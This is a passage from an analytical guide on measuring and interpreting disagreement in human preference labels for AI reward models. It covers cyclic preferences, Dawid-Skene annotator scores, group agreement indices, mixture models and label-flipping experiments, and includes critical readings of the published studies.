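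RewardBench 2 tests how well models pick good answers from several. The combined model averaged 57.6 percent on it when built on a small language model, compared with 55.9 percent for Bradley-Terry and 56.4 percent for the best purely cyclic model. When built on a larger language model, it scored 71.0 percent, compared with 70.1 percent for Bradley-Terry.

These gains are too small to show much. Huang and colleagues emphasise the improvement on questions with several equally good answers. But the percentages imply that this category has only 102 items, and the advantage over the best rival is one item with each language model. When they removed one of the constraints from a larger version of the combined model, its average rose to 71.3 percent, above the best result for the full design.

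The ranking and cyclic parts aren't fully separate either. The theory requires the numbers in the lists to average zero, but Huang and colleagues found averages of about 0.13 and −0.51 in one trained model. They accept that the cyclic part may include some of the ranking. An auditor therefore can't use its size to measure how circular people's preferences are.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in a language model's repeated choices as a mixture of several transitive rankings, as in the example of the advisor with three classrooms. For human data, this would suggest looking for groups of annotators with different rankings before concluding that any one annotator's preferences are circular.

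### What people have measured

There is little evidence on how often people's judgments of AI responses form majority cycles. Huang and colleagues tested their model's ability to learn cycles using artificial ones built from UltraFeedback's ratings of different qualities. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) measured intransitive choices on responses from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, but it used Llama 3 models as judges instead of people. The 8-billion-parameter version had an overall intransitivity rate of 10.8 percent.

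Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study from outside AI, by Kurrild-Klitgaard, as evidence that cyclic preferences occur in the real world. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* calls violations of transitivity relatively scarce, but it relies on Regenwetter and colleagues for this and so adds no independent support. The paper still recommends reporting the share of intransitive triads alongside any ranking built from paired choices.

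A developer who wants the rate for a preference dataset will have to collect new labels. The design suggested earlier has two annotators label each of 300 pairs. Using five annotators instead would take 1,500 labels, not counting repeats.

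## Reading disagreement when criteria conflict

In two hypothetical datasets, every pair consists of a detailed response and a brief one. In the noisy dataset, all annotators find the detailed response better, but each picks it with a probability of only 0.75. In the divided dataset, 75 percent of annotators always pick the detailed response and 25 percent always pick the brief one.

| Measure | Noisy dataset | Divided dataset |
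|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Kappa or alpha | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bradley-Terry score difference | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Repeat agreement | 62.5% | 100% |

Repeat agreement is the only one of these measures that separates the two datasets, as it was for a similar pair of populations in the first section. The difference matters because the datasets need opposite treatment. A majority vote of three picks the detailed response 84 percent of the time in either dataset. This corrects mistakes in the noisy dataset, but in the divided one it overrides people who actually preferred the other response.

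Real datasets will usually fall somewhere between the two. If an annotator picks A with probability p, the chance of a different answer on a repeat is 2p(1 − p). Averaging over annotators gives

repeat agreement − raw agreement = 2 × the variance of p between annotators.

If annotators repeat 80 percent of their own choices but agree with each other on 65 percent, 20 of the 35 percentage points of disagreement come from individuals changing their own answers, and the other 15 come from lasting differences between people. With 400 pairs for each rate, the 15-point estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points. The calculation overstates the lasting differences if annotators remember their earlier answers, and it counts a lasting misunderstanding of the instructions as a difference between people.

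### Diverging preferences in two datasets

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues looked for opposed preferences in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverge on 39 percent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's.

A stricter subset includes only comparisons in which each response was significantly preferred by at least one annotator. This subset makes up 11 percent of MultiPref and 15 percent of HelpSteer2, so which dataset looks more divided depends on how strictly one defines disagreement.

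The definition identifies opposed labels, which can also come from annotators' mistakes. Suppose four annotators all prefer the same response, but each picks the wrong one 10 percent of the time. Their labels will conflict on 34 percent of pairs, and most of those pairs would count as diverging if half of all preferences were significant. With three annotators, labels would conflict on 27 percent of pairs. The number of annotators per pair could therefore explain part of the gap between the datasets, since MultiPref has four and HelpSteer2 has three to five.

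To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes.

| Cause | What annotators may differ over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
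| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Refusals because the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer the request at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a mistake or broken text matters, if noticed | 14% | 24% |

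In one example of verbosity, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers have 356 and 53 words. The percentages add up to about 160% in each dataset because a pair can have several causes. Some pairs also seem to appear twice in the refusal rows, once under the reason for the refusal and once under what the annotators compared it with.

Three authors then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset with these causes. Their kappa, which counted a match only when two people chose exactly the same set of causes, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. That is respectable for such a loosely defined task, but the three had written the categories themselves, so outsiders would probably agree less.

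The percentages are also rough. Zhang and colleagues don't say which sample the figures come from, but 19 of the 20 are even numbers, which suggests the 50-pair samples. If so, the 38 percent for verbosity has a margin of error of about 13 points.

### Whether most disagreement is error

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes and not from annotators' errors. The last row of the table, where errors account for only 14 and 24 percent, can't confirm this because it covers mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts. No category covers an annotator who misclicked or stopped reading. If someone carelessly picked the 53-word answer about necklaces, the pair would still be classified under verbosity, because length is the difference that a reader can see.

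The row does support the narrower claim that most disagreements in HelpSteer2 do not involve a mistake in a response that one side might have missed. This would hold even if the true figure were 36 percent, the top of its margin of error. There is usually a sensible reason for preferring either response, but nobody asked the annotators whether they had that reason in mind.

The table also covers only diverging pairs. Many unanimous pairs probably contain one long and one short answer too, and without a count of those, we can't tell whether a difference in length makes disagreement more likely. An auditor could have the same people label a mixture of diverging and unanimous pairs without telling them which are which.

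A more direct test is to take 100 diverging pairs on which one annotator chose against all the others, and show each pair to that annotator again after two weeks. If everyone shares the same preference and errs 10 percent of the time, about 90 of the 100 choices will change. If the dissenters really prefer the other response, hardly any will. The test takes only 100 labels, and the result should be clear even if some dissenters remember their first answer.

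### Choosing in a circle with three criteria

Conflicting criteria can also make a single annotator's choices inconsistent. An annotator who compares three responses on accuracy, clarity and tone, and in each pair picks the one that wins on at least two of the three, can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
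| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An annotator who judges responses on accuracy, clarity and tone might prefer whichever response wins on at least two of the three. If A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and tone, the annotator's preferences form a cycle, even though the annotator applied one rule throughout and would make the same choices next month. Majority voting can produce the same kind of cycle, with voters in place of criteria.

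Kenneth May described this mechanism in 1954. He asked 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and 17 of them made circular choices, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

The circle arises because the rule counts wins and ignores their size. An annotator who added up the scores would find all three responses tied at 6. With unequal weights, one response might score highest, but a weighted sum cannot produce a circle because it gives each response a single total. Circular choices are therefore evidence against fixed weights if they recur when the annotator sees the pairs again.

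If the three criteria rank responses independently and at random, the two-out-of-three rule makes about one triad in 18 (5.6 percent) circular. The rate will be lower if responses that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the others, and higher if the criteria conflict. This effect is hard to notice in practice because random error can produce as many circular triads. An annotator with a firm ranking who errs on 10 percent of comparisons makes up to 9 percent of triads circular.

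In 1969, Amos Tversky got people to make circular choices using only two criteria. He offered them gambles in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. People tended to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours, but the better chance when comparing the two ends of the series, where the difference in chances was obvious. The annotator in an earlier example followed the same kind of rule, judging by accuracy when the gap was large and otherwise by length.

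Tversky designed the gambles to produce circular choices, and he selected eight of 18 students because their first answers suggested that they might choose this way. So his results show that people can make circular choices, but not how often they do. Regenwetter and colleagues later argued that changing but transitive preferences could account for such data.

### Cycles that researchers built from ratings

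In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built cycles of AI responses to test their general preference model, which can represent circular preferences. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated responses for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three responses in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first, with the criterion changing from one pair to the next.

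In the researchers' example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. Honesty alone would give the ranking C, A, B. The cycle appears only because the researchers switched to helpfulness to compare B with C. Whenever two criteria disagree about a pair of responses, and a third response ranks between them on one of those criteria, the same procedure will produce a cycle. No annotator made these choices, so the datasets can't show how often people's preferences are circular. An appendix gives several examples meant to show that cycles can occur without a change of criterion, but they are too few to establish how often this happens.

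The researchers built four such datasets, with 216 to 363 instances each. Bradley-Terry models predicted 62.4, 61.6, 50.0 and 62.9 percent of the choices correctly, while the general preference model reached 100 percent on all four. Any ranking of a cycle of three gets one or two of the three choices right, so a Bradley-Terry model can get at most 67 percent right. Three of the four results are close to that limit, although the abstract likens the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing. The researchers trained the models for 50 passes and tested them on the same datasets, though with different comparison pairs. The 100 percent is therefore better evidence that the general preference model can represent cycles than that it can predict new ones.

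In its simplest form, the model gives each response two numbers, x and y, and calculates the log-odds that A beats B as

x(A)y(B) − y(A)x(B).

If three responses are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next with log-odds of 0.866, or a probability of 70 percent.

This simple form can't represent a fourth response that beats all three, such as one that is better on every criterion. The positions of the three responses add up to zero, so the fourth response's log-odds against them also add up to zero and can't all be positive. Huang and colleagues prove that the model needs at least two such pairs of numbers per response to represent a cycle with a clear winner. They also show that, for any fixed number of pairs, there is some cycle with a clear winner that the model can't represent, so their own model adds an ordinary score.

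The general preference model also scored higher than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, a test of reward models, by 7.4 points with a small language model and 1.3 points with a larger one. This isn't evidence that people's preferences are circular either, because RewardBench only compares a good response with a worse one and so contains no circular preferences.

### Asking about each criterion separately

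If annotators disagree because they weigh helpfulness against safety differently, a developer can ask them to judge each one separately. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Safe RLHF* for responses to prompts such as "How to become a serial killer". One response to that prompt answers the question, and the other refuses and warns of the legal risks. The answer is more helpful and the refusal is safer, so an annotator who can pick only one winner must decide which matters more.

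Annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm, and then ranked the responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness. For comparison, the researchers also collected a single overall preference for responses from their first round of training.

| Label | Agreement between annotators | Chance-corrected, if annotators had to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness alone | 69.00% | 0.38 |
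| Safety alone | 66.53% | 0.33 |
| One overall preference | 61.65% | 0.23 |

A gain of 5 to 7 points is about what one would expect if the criteria conflicted on many of the pairs. Suppose annotators agree 67.8 percent of the time (the average of the two separate rates) when both criteria favor the same response, and 50 percent of the time when the criteria conflict. Overall agreement would then be 61.65 percent if the criteria conflicted on about a third of pairs. Dai and colleagues don't give the number of comparisons behind each rate, so the margins of error are unknown.

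They also report that the researchers checked 10 percent of the labels and approved at least 90 percent of the separate labels in that sample, but less than 80 percent of the overall ones. The approval rate seems to be a lenient measure. If two annotators each match a researcher on 90 percent of the same two-way choices, they must match each other on at least 80 percent, yet these annotators agreed on only 67 to 69 percent. The researchers may have approved any label they found acceptable instead of labelling the pairs independently, or the approval and agreement rates may come from different data.

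In early discussions with the annotation team, Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers could struggle to judge the criteria separately, as "artificially decoupled preference dimensions", and wrote two guides to help them. Someone who finds a response shocking may still mark it as less helpful. Separating the criteria also doesn't settle what "helpful" means, and annotators still disagreed about helpfulness on 31 percent of comparisons.

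Two related datasets offer weaker evidence. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a model trained on separate labels scored 85.57 percent for helpfulness and 82.57 percent for harmlessness. A model trained on a combined ranking scored 65.07 and 68.64 percent, and the paper attributes the difference to ambiguity in the combined labels. But the training methods also differed. Two other versions took safety from a classifier instead of from rankings, and they scored only 64.50 and 59.07 percent for harmlessness, below the model trained on combined labels. The scores evidently depend heavily on how a developer uses the safety labels.

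*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) likewise reports better models from separate labels, again with a different training method for each kind of label. Its annotators also gave both separate and overall labels to the same pairs of responses, which is more useful to an auditor. An auditor can then pick out the pairs on which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict and count how often the overall label goes to the more helpful response. This shows how annotators traded one criterion against the other, which a dataset with only one kind of label can't show.

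### What is lost when the criteria are recombined

A language model has to give one answer, so a developer who separates the criteria has to recombine them. Dai and colleagues compared two ways of doing this.

The simpler way is to subtract a multiple of the harm score from the helpfulness score. Suppose response B scores 2 points higher than A on helpfulness and 1.5 points higher on harm. With a weight of 1, B wins by half a point, but with a weight of 2, A wins by one point. The researchers tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one criterion at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the researchers' preferred method.

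Safe RLHF sets a limit on harm and trains the model to be as helpful as possible within it. During training, the weight on harm rises when the average harm score is above the limit and falls when it is below. Over three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the paper's test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent, while people's ratings of helpfulness also improved. However, because the limit applies to the average, very safe answers to some prompts can offset a harmful answer to another.

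When helpfulness and safety are labeled separately, researchers choose how much harm to accept for more helpfulness by setting a weight or a limit. They can't get this tradeoff from the labels, because an annotator who ranks response B as more helpful and response A as safer hasn't said which they prefer overall. An overall preference includes that judgment and, unlike a fixed weight, allows it to vary with the prompt. The same annotator might accept some risk in an answer about rock climbing but none in an answer about drug doses.

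Developers can keep both kinds of information by also asking for the overall preference, at least on a random sample and on every pair where the criteria conflict. They can then check their chosen weight against those preferences.

### Strict guidelines

Developers can also keep a single label and tell annotators how to weigh the criteria. In the divided dataset at the start of this section, a rule that detail always comes before brevity would raise agreement from 62.5 to 100 percent, and kappa from 0.25 to 1, if everyone followed it. A rule that brevity always comes first would raise both by the same amount, with every label reversed. Agreement therefore measures only how consistently annotators apply the rule they were given, not whether it is the right rule.

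The main objection to strict guidelines is that the labels no longer record what some annotators prefer. The 25 percent who wanted brevity still want it, but a developer who sees a kappa of 1 may conclude that everyone prefers detail. Dai and colleagues kept only about 70 of roughly 200 candidates, those who matched the researchers' answers at least 90 percent of the time. They didn't demand complete agreement, partly because this could introduce more of the research team's own biases.

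Strict guidelines can still be justified, because some disagreement has nothing to do with values. When annotators read a word such as "helpful" differently, clearer instructions are the right remedy, as Ghafouri and colleagues also argue. A guideline that tells annotators to check facts before judging style could also settle some of the disputes over errors without suppressing differences in taste.

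Leaving the weighting to annotators isn't neutral either, because it then depends on whom the developer hired. HelpSteer2's annotators all worked in the United States, and MultiPref's were 189 people recruited through one website. If 60 percent of a different pool wanted brevity, the majority label would reverse even though no guideline had changed. A written rule at least lets outsiders see the weighting and object to it.

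AI judges also apply unstated weights to conflicting criteria. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge diverging pairs from MultiPref in which one response complied with a request and the other refused. The judge chose the complying response 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. They also examined the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. In 21 of these, the disagreement was over whether to comply, and the benchmark's judge favored the complying response every time. If a developer's policy is to refuse whenever some users would want a refusal, its model will score badly on such a benchmark even if it follows the policy perfectly.

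For refusals, giving annotators a strict rule seems better than letting each one decide, because a company needs one policy that it can explain. This argument is much weaker for verbosity and format, where a model could give different users different answers. Verbosity and format were also among the most common causes of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' samples.

Before adopting a rule, a developer can have the same annotators label 200 pairs with and without it and check whose labels change. In the divided dataset, a rule that favors detail changes a quarter of all labels, all from annotators who wanted brevity. Suppose a clearer guideline helps annotators in the noisy dataset pick the better response 90 percent of the time instead of 75. Agreement then rises to 82 percent, and the changed labels are spread across all annotators.

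A group that had misread the instructions would also change its labels together, so the pattern alone can't distinguish a misunderstanding from a suppressed preference. It can help to ask annotators two questions about each pair, "Which response do the guidelines favor?" and "Which would you rather receive?" If they agree on the first but split on the second, the rule is clear but they still disagree about how to weigh the criteria.

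## Scoring individual annotators and groups

When agreement is low, a few annotators may be responsible. There are three common ways to score individual annotators to check this.

| Score | What the dataset must contain | What a low score may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known-answer questions right | Pairs in which one response is indisputably better | Carelessness or missing knowledge |
| Agreement with the majority of the others | Annotator identifiers and at least three labels per pair | Carelessness, missing knowledge or an unusual preference |
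| Estimated accuracy from a Dawid-Skene model | Identifiers, overlapping labels and many labels per annotator | The same |

A known-answer question might pair a correct answer to a sum with an incorrect one. An annotator who guesses at random would pass Lv and colleagues' test, which has 20 pairs and an 80 percent pass mark, only 0.6 percent of the time. But an annotator whose long-run accuracy is 80 percent would fail 37 percent of the time, and one whose accuracy is 70 percent would pass 24 percent of the time. The test therefore excludes nearly everyone who clicks at random but doesn't reliably separate fair annotators from good ones.

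Known-answer questions don't penalise unusual tastes, because people who want brevity and people who want detail can both pass. But these questions don't measure how carefully someone chooses between two good love poems.

Scoring annotators by their agreement with the majority requires no known answers, but it does require a clear majority. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) examined safety labels for 990 chatbot conversations. About a quarter of the conversations had similar numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" votes, with 15 to 25 on each side. If a developer had collected only three or five labels on one of these conversations, chance would have largely determined the majority label and any annotator's score for matching it.

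### The Dawid-Skene model, step by step

A simple majority also counts a careless annotator's vote as much as a careful one's. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) proposed a way to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the right answers, and applied it to patients' medical records.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the method to MultiPref and HelpSteer2. (They are a different team from the Huang and colleagues who built the cyclic reward model.) They reduced each label to A, tie or B, and assumed that every pair has a hidden true label of the same three kinds. Each annotator has a table of nine probabilities, which gives the chance of each answer for each true label. The estimation then goes as follows:

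1. Start with a guess at the true label of each pair, usually the shares of the votes.
2. Fill in each annotator's table by counting how often they gave each answer when the true label was A, tie or B. If a pair is 80 percent likely to be an A, it counts as 0.8 of an A. Also estimate how common each true label is overall.
3. Recalculate the probability of each true label for every pair, using the new tables.
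4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.
5. Score each annotator by averaging the three probabilities of a correct answer.

Step 3 can favor a label that most annotators didn't pick. Suppose there are only two labels, A and B, and they are equally common. Annotator 1 is right 90 percent of the time, and annotators 2 and 3 are right 60 percent of the time. Annotator 1 picks A and the other two pick B. The weight for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the weight for B is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The model therefore gives A a probability of 0.144/0.180, or 80 percent.

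Dawid-Skene works well if each item has one true label and some annotators are much worse than others. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 annotators, two of them adversarial. With three labels per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.2 percent of the true labels and majority voting recovered 81.2 percent. Without the adversarial annotators, its advantage over majority voting shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

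### What the scores on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 mean

The average score on MultiPref was 0.646. Huang and colleagues counted 227 annotators, most of whom scored between 0.5 and 0.8. They found that the few who scored below 0.4 were mainly people who had labelled too few pairs for the model to estimate their accuracy reliably.

The arithmetic supports this explanation. If an annotator's true score is 0.65 and their labels are spread evenly over the three true labels, the margin of error is about 0.07 with 184 labels, the average for MultiPref. With ten labels it is about 0.30, so an ordinary annotator could score as low as 0.35 by chance. An auditor should set a minimum number of labels before acting on any score.

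An annotator who answers at random scores one third, as does one who always answers A. An annotator who identifies every true A and B but never declares a tie scores 1 on A, 1 on B and 0 on ties, which average 0.667. The MultiPref mean of 0.646 is therefore close to the best possible score for someone who always picks a winner.

The model estimated the true label as "tie" for 29 percent of MultiPref's pairs, compared with 12 percent under a simple vote. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that it identifies ambiguous pairs. But the hidden labels only group pairs that receive similar votes, so some of these "ties" may be pairs on which people have firm and opposite preferences. Annotators who pick a winner on such a pair are still counted as wrong.

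The HelpSteer2 scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. The data has no annotator identifiers, so the researchers scored the six positions in each pair's list of labels as if each were an annotator. They acknowledge that a position doesn't identify a person, but argue that the positions differ systematically. For example, the first three have higher average ratings, and the fourth and fifth have larger gaps between the two responses.

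HelpSteer2's collection rules could produce that pattern even if the annotators did not differ. If the list follows the order of collection, the fourth and fifth positions contain only the extra ratings of disputed samples.

### Scoring a consistent minority as unreliable

Suppose five annotators judge pairs that each contain a brief response and a longer one. In 60 percent of pairs, the longer response has more useful detail. In the other 40 percent, it only adds padding, so all five annotators prefer the brief one. Annotators 1 to 4 want detail but choose against their own preference 10 percent of the time, while annotator 5 wants brevity and always chooses the response they prefer.

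| Annotator | Repeat agreement | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4, who want detail | 82% | 0.90 |
| 5, who wants brevity | 100% | 0.40 |
| Someone who tosses a coin, for comparison | 50% | 0.50 |

With enough pairs, Dawid-Skene would arrive at these accuracies, because the choices fit its assumptions exactly. Annotator 5, the most consistent of the five, gets a lower score than an annotator who tosses a coin. The model treats annotator 5's vote for a response as slight evidence against it, so if the other four split evenly, the model favors the response that annotator 5 rejected. If four annotators had wanted brevity and one had wanted detail, the scores would be reversed.

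Huang and colleagues say that their "true preference" only summarises conflicting labels and isn't meant to force a single correct answer. That is a fair defence of using it to choose a label, but not of calling the score "reliability", since the score measures how close an annotator is to the dominant preference.

Random clicking between two options gives an accuracy of about 0.5, so an annotator who scores 0.40 over 400 pairs is almost certainly either following some rule or confusing the two buttons. Repeating some pairs and checking what the rejected responses have in common should show which.

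Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether such scores can identify spammers, people who don't do the task properly. They used two datasets whose creators had already identified spammers by other means: DICES-350, in which 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and a survey of 207 crowdworkers. They ranked annotators by three scores and removed the lowest-ranked. One of the scores came from MACE, a relative of Dawid-Skene in which an annotator either gives the true label or answers by habit.

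Removing more than about 5 percent of annotators moved the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators. On the survey, no method classified people as spammers or genuine more accurately than removing nobody did. At every cut-off, at least half of the people removed were therefore genuine, because removing a group improves accuracy only if more than half of its members are spammers.

Fleisig and colleagues also found that most spammers looked like other annotators, and that the recognisable ones gave unusually fixed answers rather than random ones. This result is partly built into the data, because *DICES Dataset* (2023) reports removing 19 people for reasons such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

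Annotators who always give the same answer are less of a problem in forced choices. If most conversations are safe, someone who always clicks "safe" will often agree with the others. But someone who always clicks the left-hand response will agree with them only half the time if the order is random, and will therefore get a low score. Annotators who always choose the longer response are harder to catch. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding questions with known answers and records of working time, which don't depend on agreement with other annotators.

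### Whether the scores allow for difficulty

In Huang and colleagues' equations, the probability of an answer depends only on the annotator and the true label, with no term for the pair. The equations therefore don't, in general, support their claim that the scores account for the difficulty of the comparisons and so avoid unfairly penalising an annotator who labelled many ambiguous pairs.

Two equally skilled annotators might each be right on 95 percent of easy pairs and 60 percent of hard ones. If the first labels 80 easy pairs and 20 hard ones, and the second labels 20 easy and 80 hard, the model would estimate their accuracies as 0.88 and 0.67, even if it were given every true label.

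Many hard pairs have a better response, for instance when one answer contains a subtle error, so the score can depend on how many hard pairs an annotator saw. The claim would hold if the hard pairs were exactly those whose true label is a tie, because the score gives the three true labels equal weight however many ties each annotator saw. Developers can avoid the problem by assigning pairs at random, so that everyone gets a similar mixture. Other models add a difficulty parameter for each item, though it is hard to estimate from three or four labels.

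### Agreement within and across groups

Groups of annotators, such as experts and crowdworkers or people from different countries, may also disagree with each other. To check, an auditor compares agreement within each group with agreement between groups. In this example, annotators 1 and 2 belong to one group, and 3 and 4 to another.

| Annotator | Pair 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
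| 1 | A | A | A | A | B | B | A | B |
| 2 | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| 3 | A | B | A | B | B | B | A | B |
| 4 | A | B | A | B | B | B | A | A |

Annotators in the same group agree on 7 of 8 pairs, or 87.5 percent. The four combinations of annotators from different groups agree on 20 of 32 comparisons, or 62.5 percent. Corrected for chance, agreement is 0.75 within groups and 0.25 across them.

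*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) divides agreement within a group by agreement across groups and calls the result the group association index, which is 3 in this example. A value of 1 means that people agree with outsiders as much as with each other. The ratio becomes unstable as agreement across groups approaches chance, so it is best to report both agreement figures alongside it.

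A permutation test checks whether the gap could be due to chance. The auditor keeps each annotator's labels fixed, shuffles the group memberships many times, and counts how often a random grouping produces a gap at least as large. There are only three ways to split four people into two groups of two, so even the most extreme result has a one-in-three chance of arising at random. Two groups of three allow 10 divisions, and two groups of four allow 35. With two equal groups, an auditor therefore needs at least four people in each to reach significance at the 5 percent level, however many comparisons they label.

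Prabhakaran and colleagues applied this to the 104 annotators left in DICES-350 after the removals. Alpha was 0.218 among White men and 0.173 between them and everyone else, which gives an index of 1.26. Asian women agreed more with everyone else (0.134) than with each other (0.073). Each of these groups had only nine members. Some combinations of race and age had only two members, and the researchers did not test those.

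Testing many groups creates false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one is 64 percent even if no group differs. The researchers also report which results remain significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that is no greater than 5 percent times its rank divided by the number of tests. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant. For only one of 20 results to be significant, its p-value has to be 0.25 percent or less.

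In the main DICES results, only the index for White men remained statistically significant after correction. More indices did in the second dataset, in which about 4,300 people from eight world regions judged whether social media posts were offensive. The indices for North America, Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa were all above 1.2 and remained significant after correction.

Newer work has similar findings, but it also studies offensive language rather than preferences between responses. *Are you sure?* (2025) found that kappa was generally higher within demographic groups than between them in two hate-speech datasets, though the groups of annotators in one dataset were often very small. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cautions that the effects of identity depend on the task and that a group's tendency doesn't reliably predict an individual member's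 choices. Developers shouldn't adjust a person's labels because of their group.

Tastes such as a preference for brevity may not follow demographic lines. An auditor could instead group annotators by how they label, but the members of each group will then agree with each other because the auditor grouped them for labeling similarly. Comparing the groups is informative only on pairs the auditor didn't use to form them.

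### Recovering several rankings from pooled choices

A mixture model looks for groups and their rankings at the same time. In a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, each component has its own set of scores and a weight. With two components, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, the probability of choosing A over B is

0.7 × P₁(A over B) + 0.3 × P₂(A over B),

where P₁ and P₂ are ordinary Bradley-Terry probabilities.

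*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* fitted up to five components to the choices of seven language models, allowing for some choices being random. There were four tasks of 50 items each, including jokes and moral dilemmas about a self-driving car. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task in both orders, under four prompt wordings, with repeated samples.

The same model was fitted to people's answers to the car dilemmas. The largest component, with 59 percent of the weight, favored protecting children and pregnant women. A second, with 26 percent, favored protecting law-abiding and high-status people, such as doctors and executives. The remaining 15 percent had no clear description. These weights are shares of comparisons rather than people, because the model draws a component separately for each comparison. They therefore don't show whether about a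 quarter of the public holds the second view or everyone takes it about a quarter of the time.

The researchers checked whether the extra components were fitting noise by hiding a fifth of the item pairs at a time and predicting them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single ranking. But a component doesn't necessarily represent a set of values. When one model compared the populations of US cities, Denver ranked third in two components and 41st in the largest component. The researchers call this structured confusion.

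The number of components is also uncertain. The paper reports good recovery with up to four components in tests on artificial data, although the tests it lists used one, two, three and five. The method was less accurate with five, and it failed when coin tosses dominated or many components had similar scores. Four of the paper's results for language models imply more than four components, where the method is least dependable.

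Mixtures need far more comparisons per prompt than preference datasets usually have. A mixture of two rankings of n responses has 2n − 1 parameters (n − 1 score differences for each ranking, and one weight), but pooled choices give only n(n − 1)/2 proportions. That is too few for three responses (three proportions for five parameters) or four (six for seven). Five responses give enough, but the estimates may still be poor.

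Annotator identifiers make the task much easier, because the model can then assign each person to one component for all their choices. In the five-annotator example, annotator 5's choices would show up as a second ranking instead of a high error rate. But an auditor couldn't tell from one person how common that ranking is in the wider population.

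## Testing whether the measures predict the trained model

A developer who pays to raise agreement from 63 to 72 percent presumably expects a better model. One way to test this is to compare models trained on datasets with different agreement scores. HelpSteer2, for example, has a higher weighted kappa than MultiPref. Huang and colleagues, who estimated annotators' reliability with the Dawid-Skene method, also trained language models on both datasets. Yet before any correction for reliability, the models trained on MultiPref did better in all 18 comparisons, which covered two starting models, three training methods and three benchmark scores.

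The two datasets also differ in their prompts, their responses and the way annotators judged them, so this comparison doesn't prove that agreement is worthless. Damaging the labels of a single dataset keeps everything else the same.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Shen and colleagues reversed 30 percent of the labels at random in four datasets and trained reward models on the altered data. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each reward model kept.

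| Starting model | Anthropic's dataset | UltraFeedback | LMSYS (chatbot arena) | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

They call the datasets "fairly robust" and later "extremely noise invariant". Those descriptions are reasonable for most of the table but not for the 78.9 percent result. Reporting results as shares of the best accuracy makes the losses look small, because a reward model that guesses still gets 50 percent right. If the best accuracy was 70 percent, keeping 95.4 percent of it gives 66.8 percent accuracy, which preserves 84 percent of the advantage over guessing. Keeping 78.9 percent gives 55.2 percent accuracy, which preserves only 26 percent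 of that advantage.

The chat version of Llama 2 did much better on Anthropic's dataset, but its developers had already trained it on part of that dataset. It may have learned many of the preferences before it saw any flipped labels.

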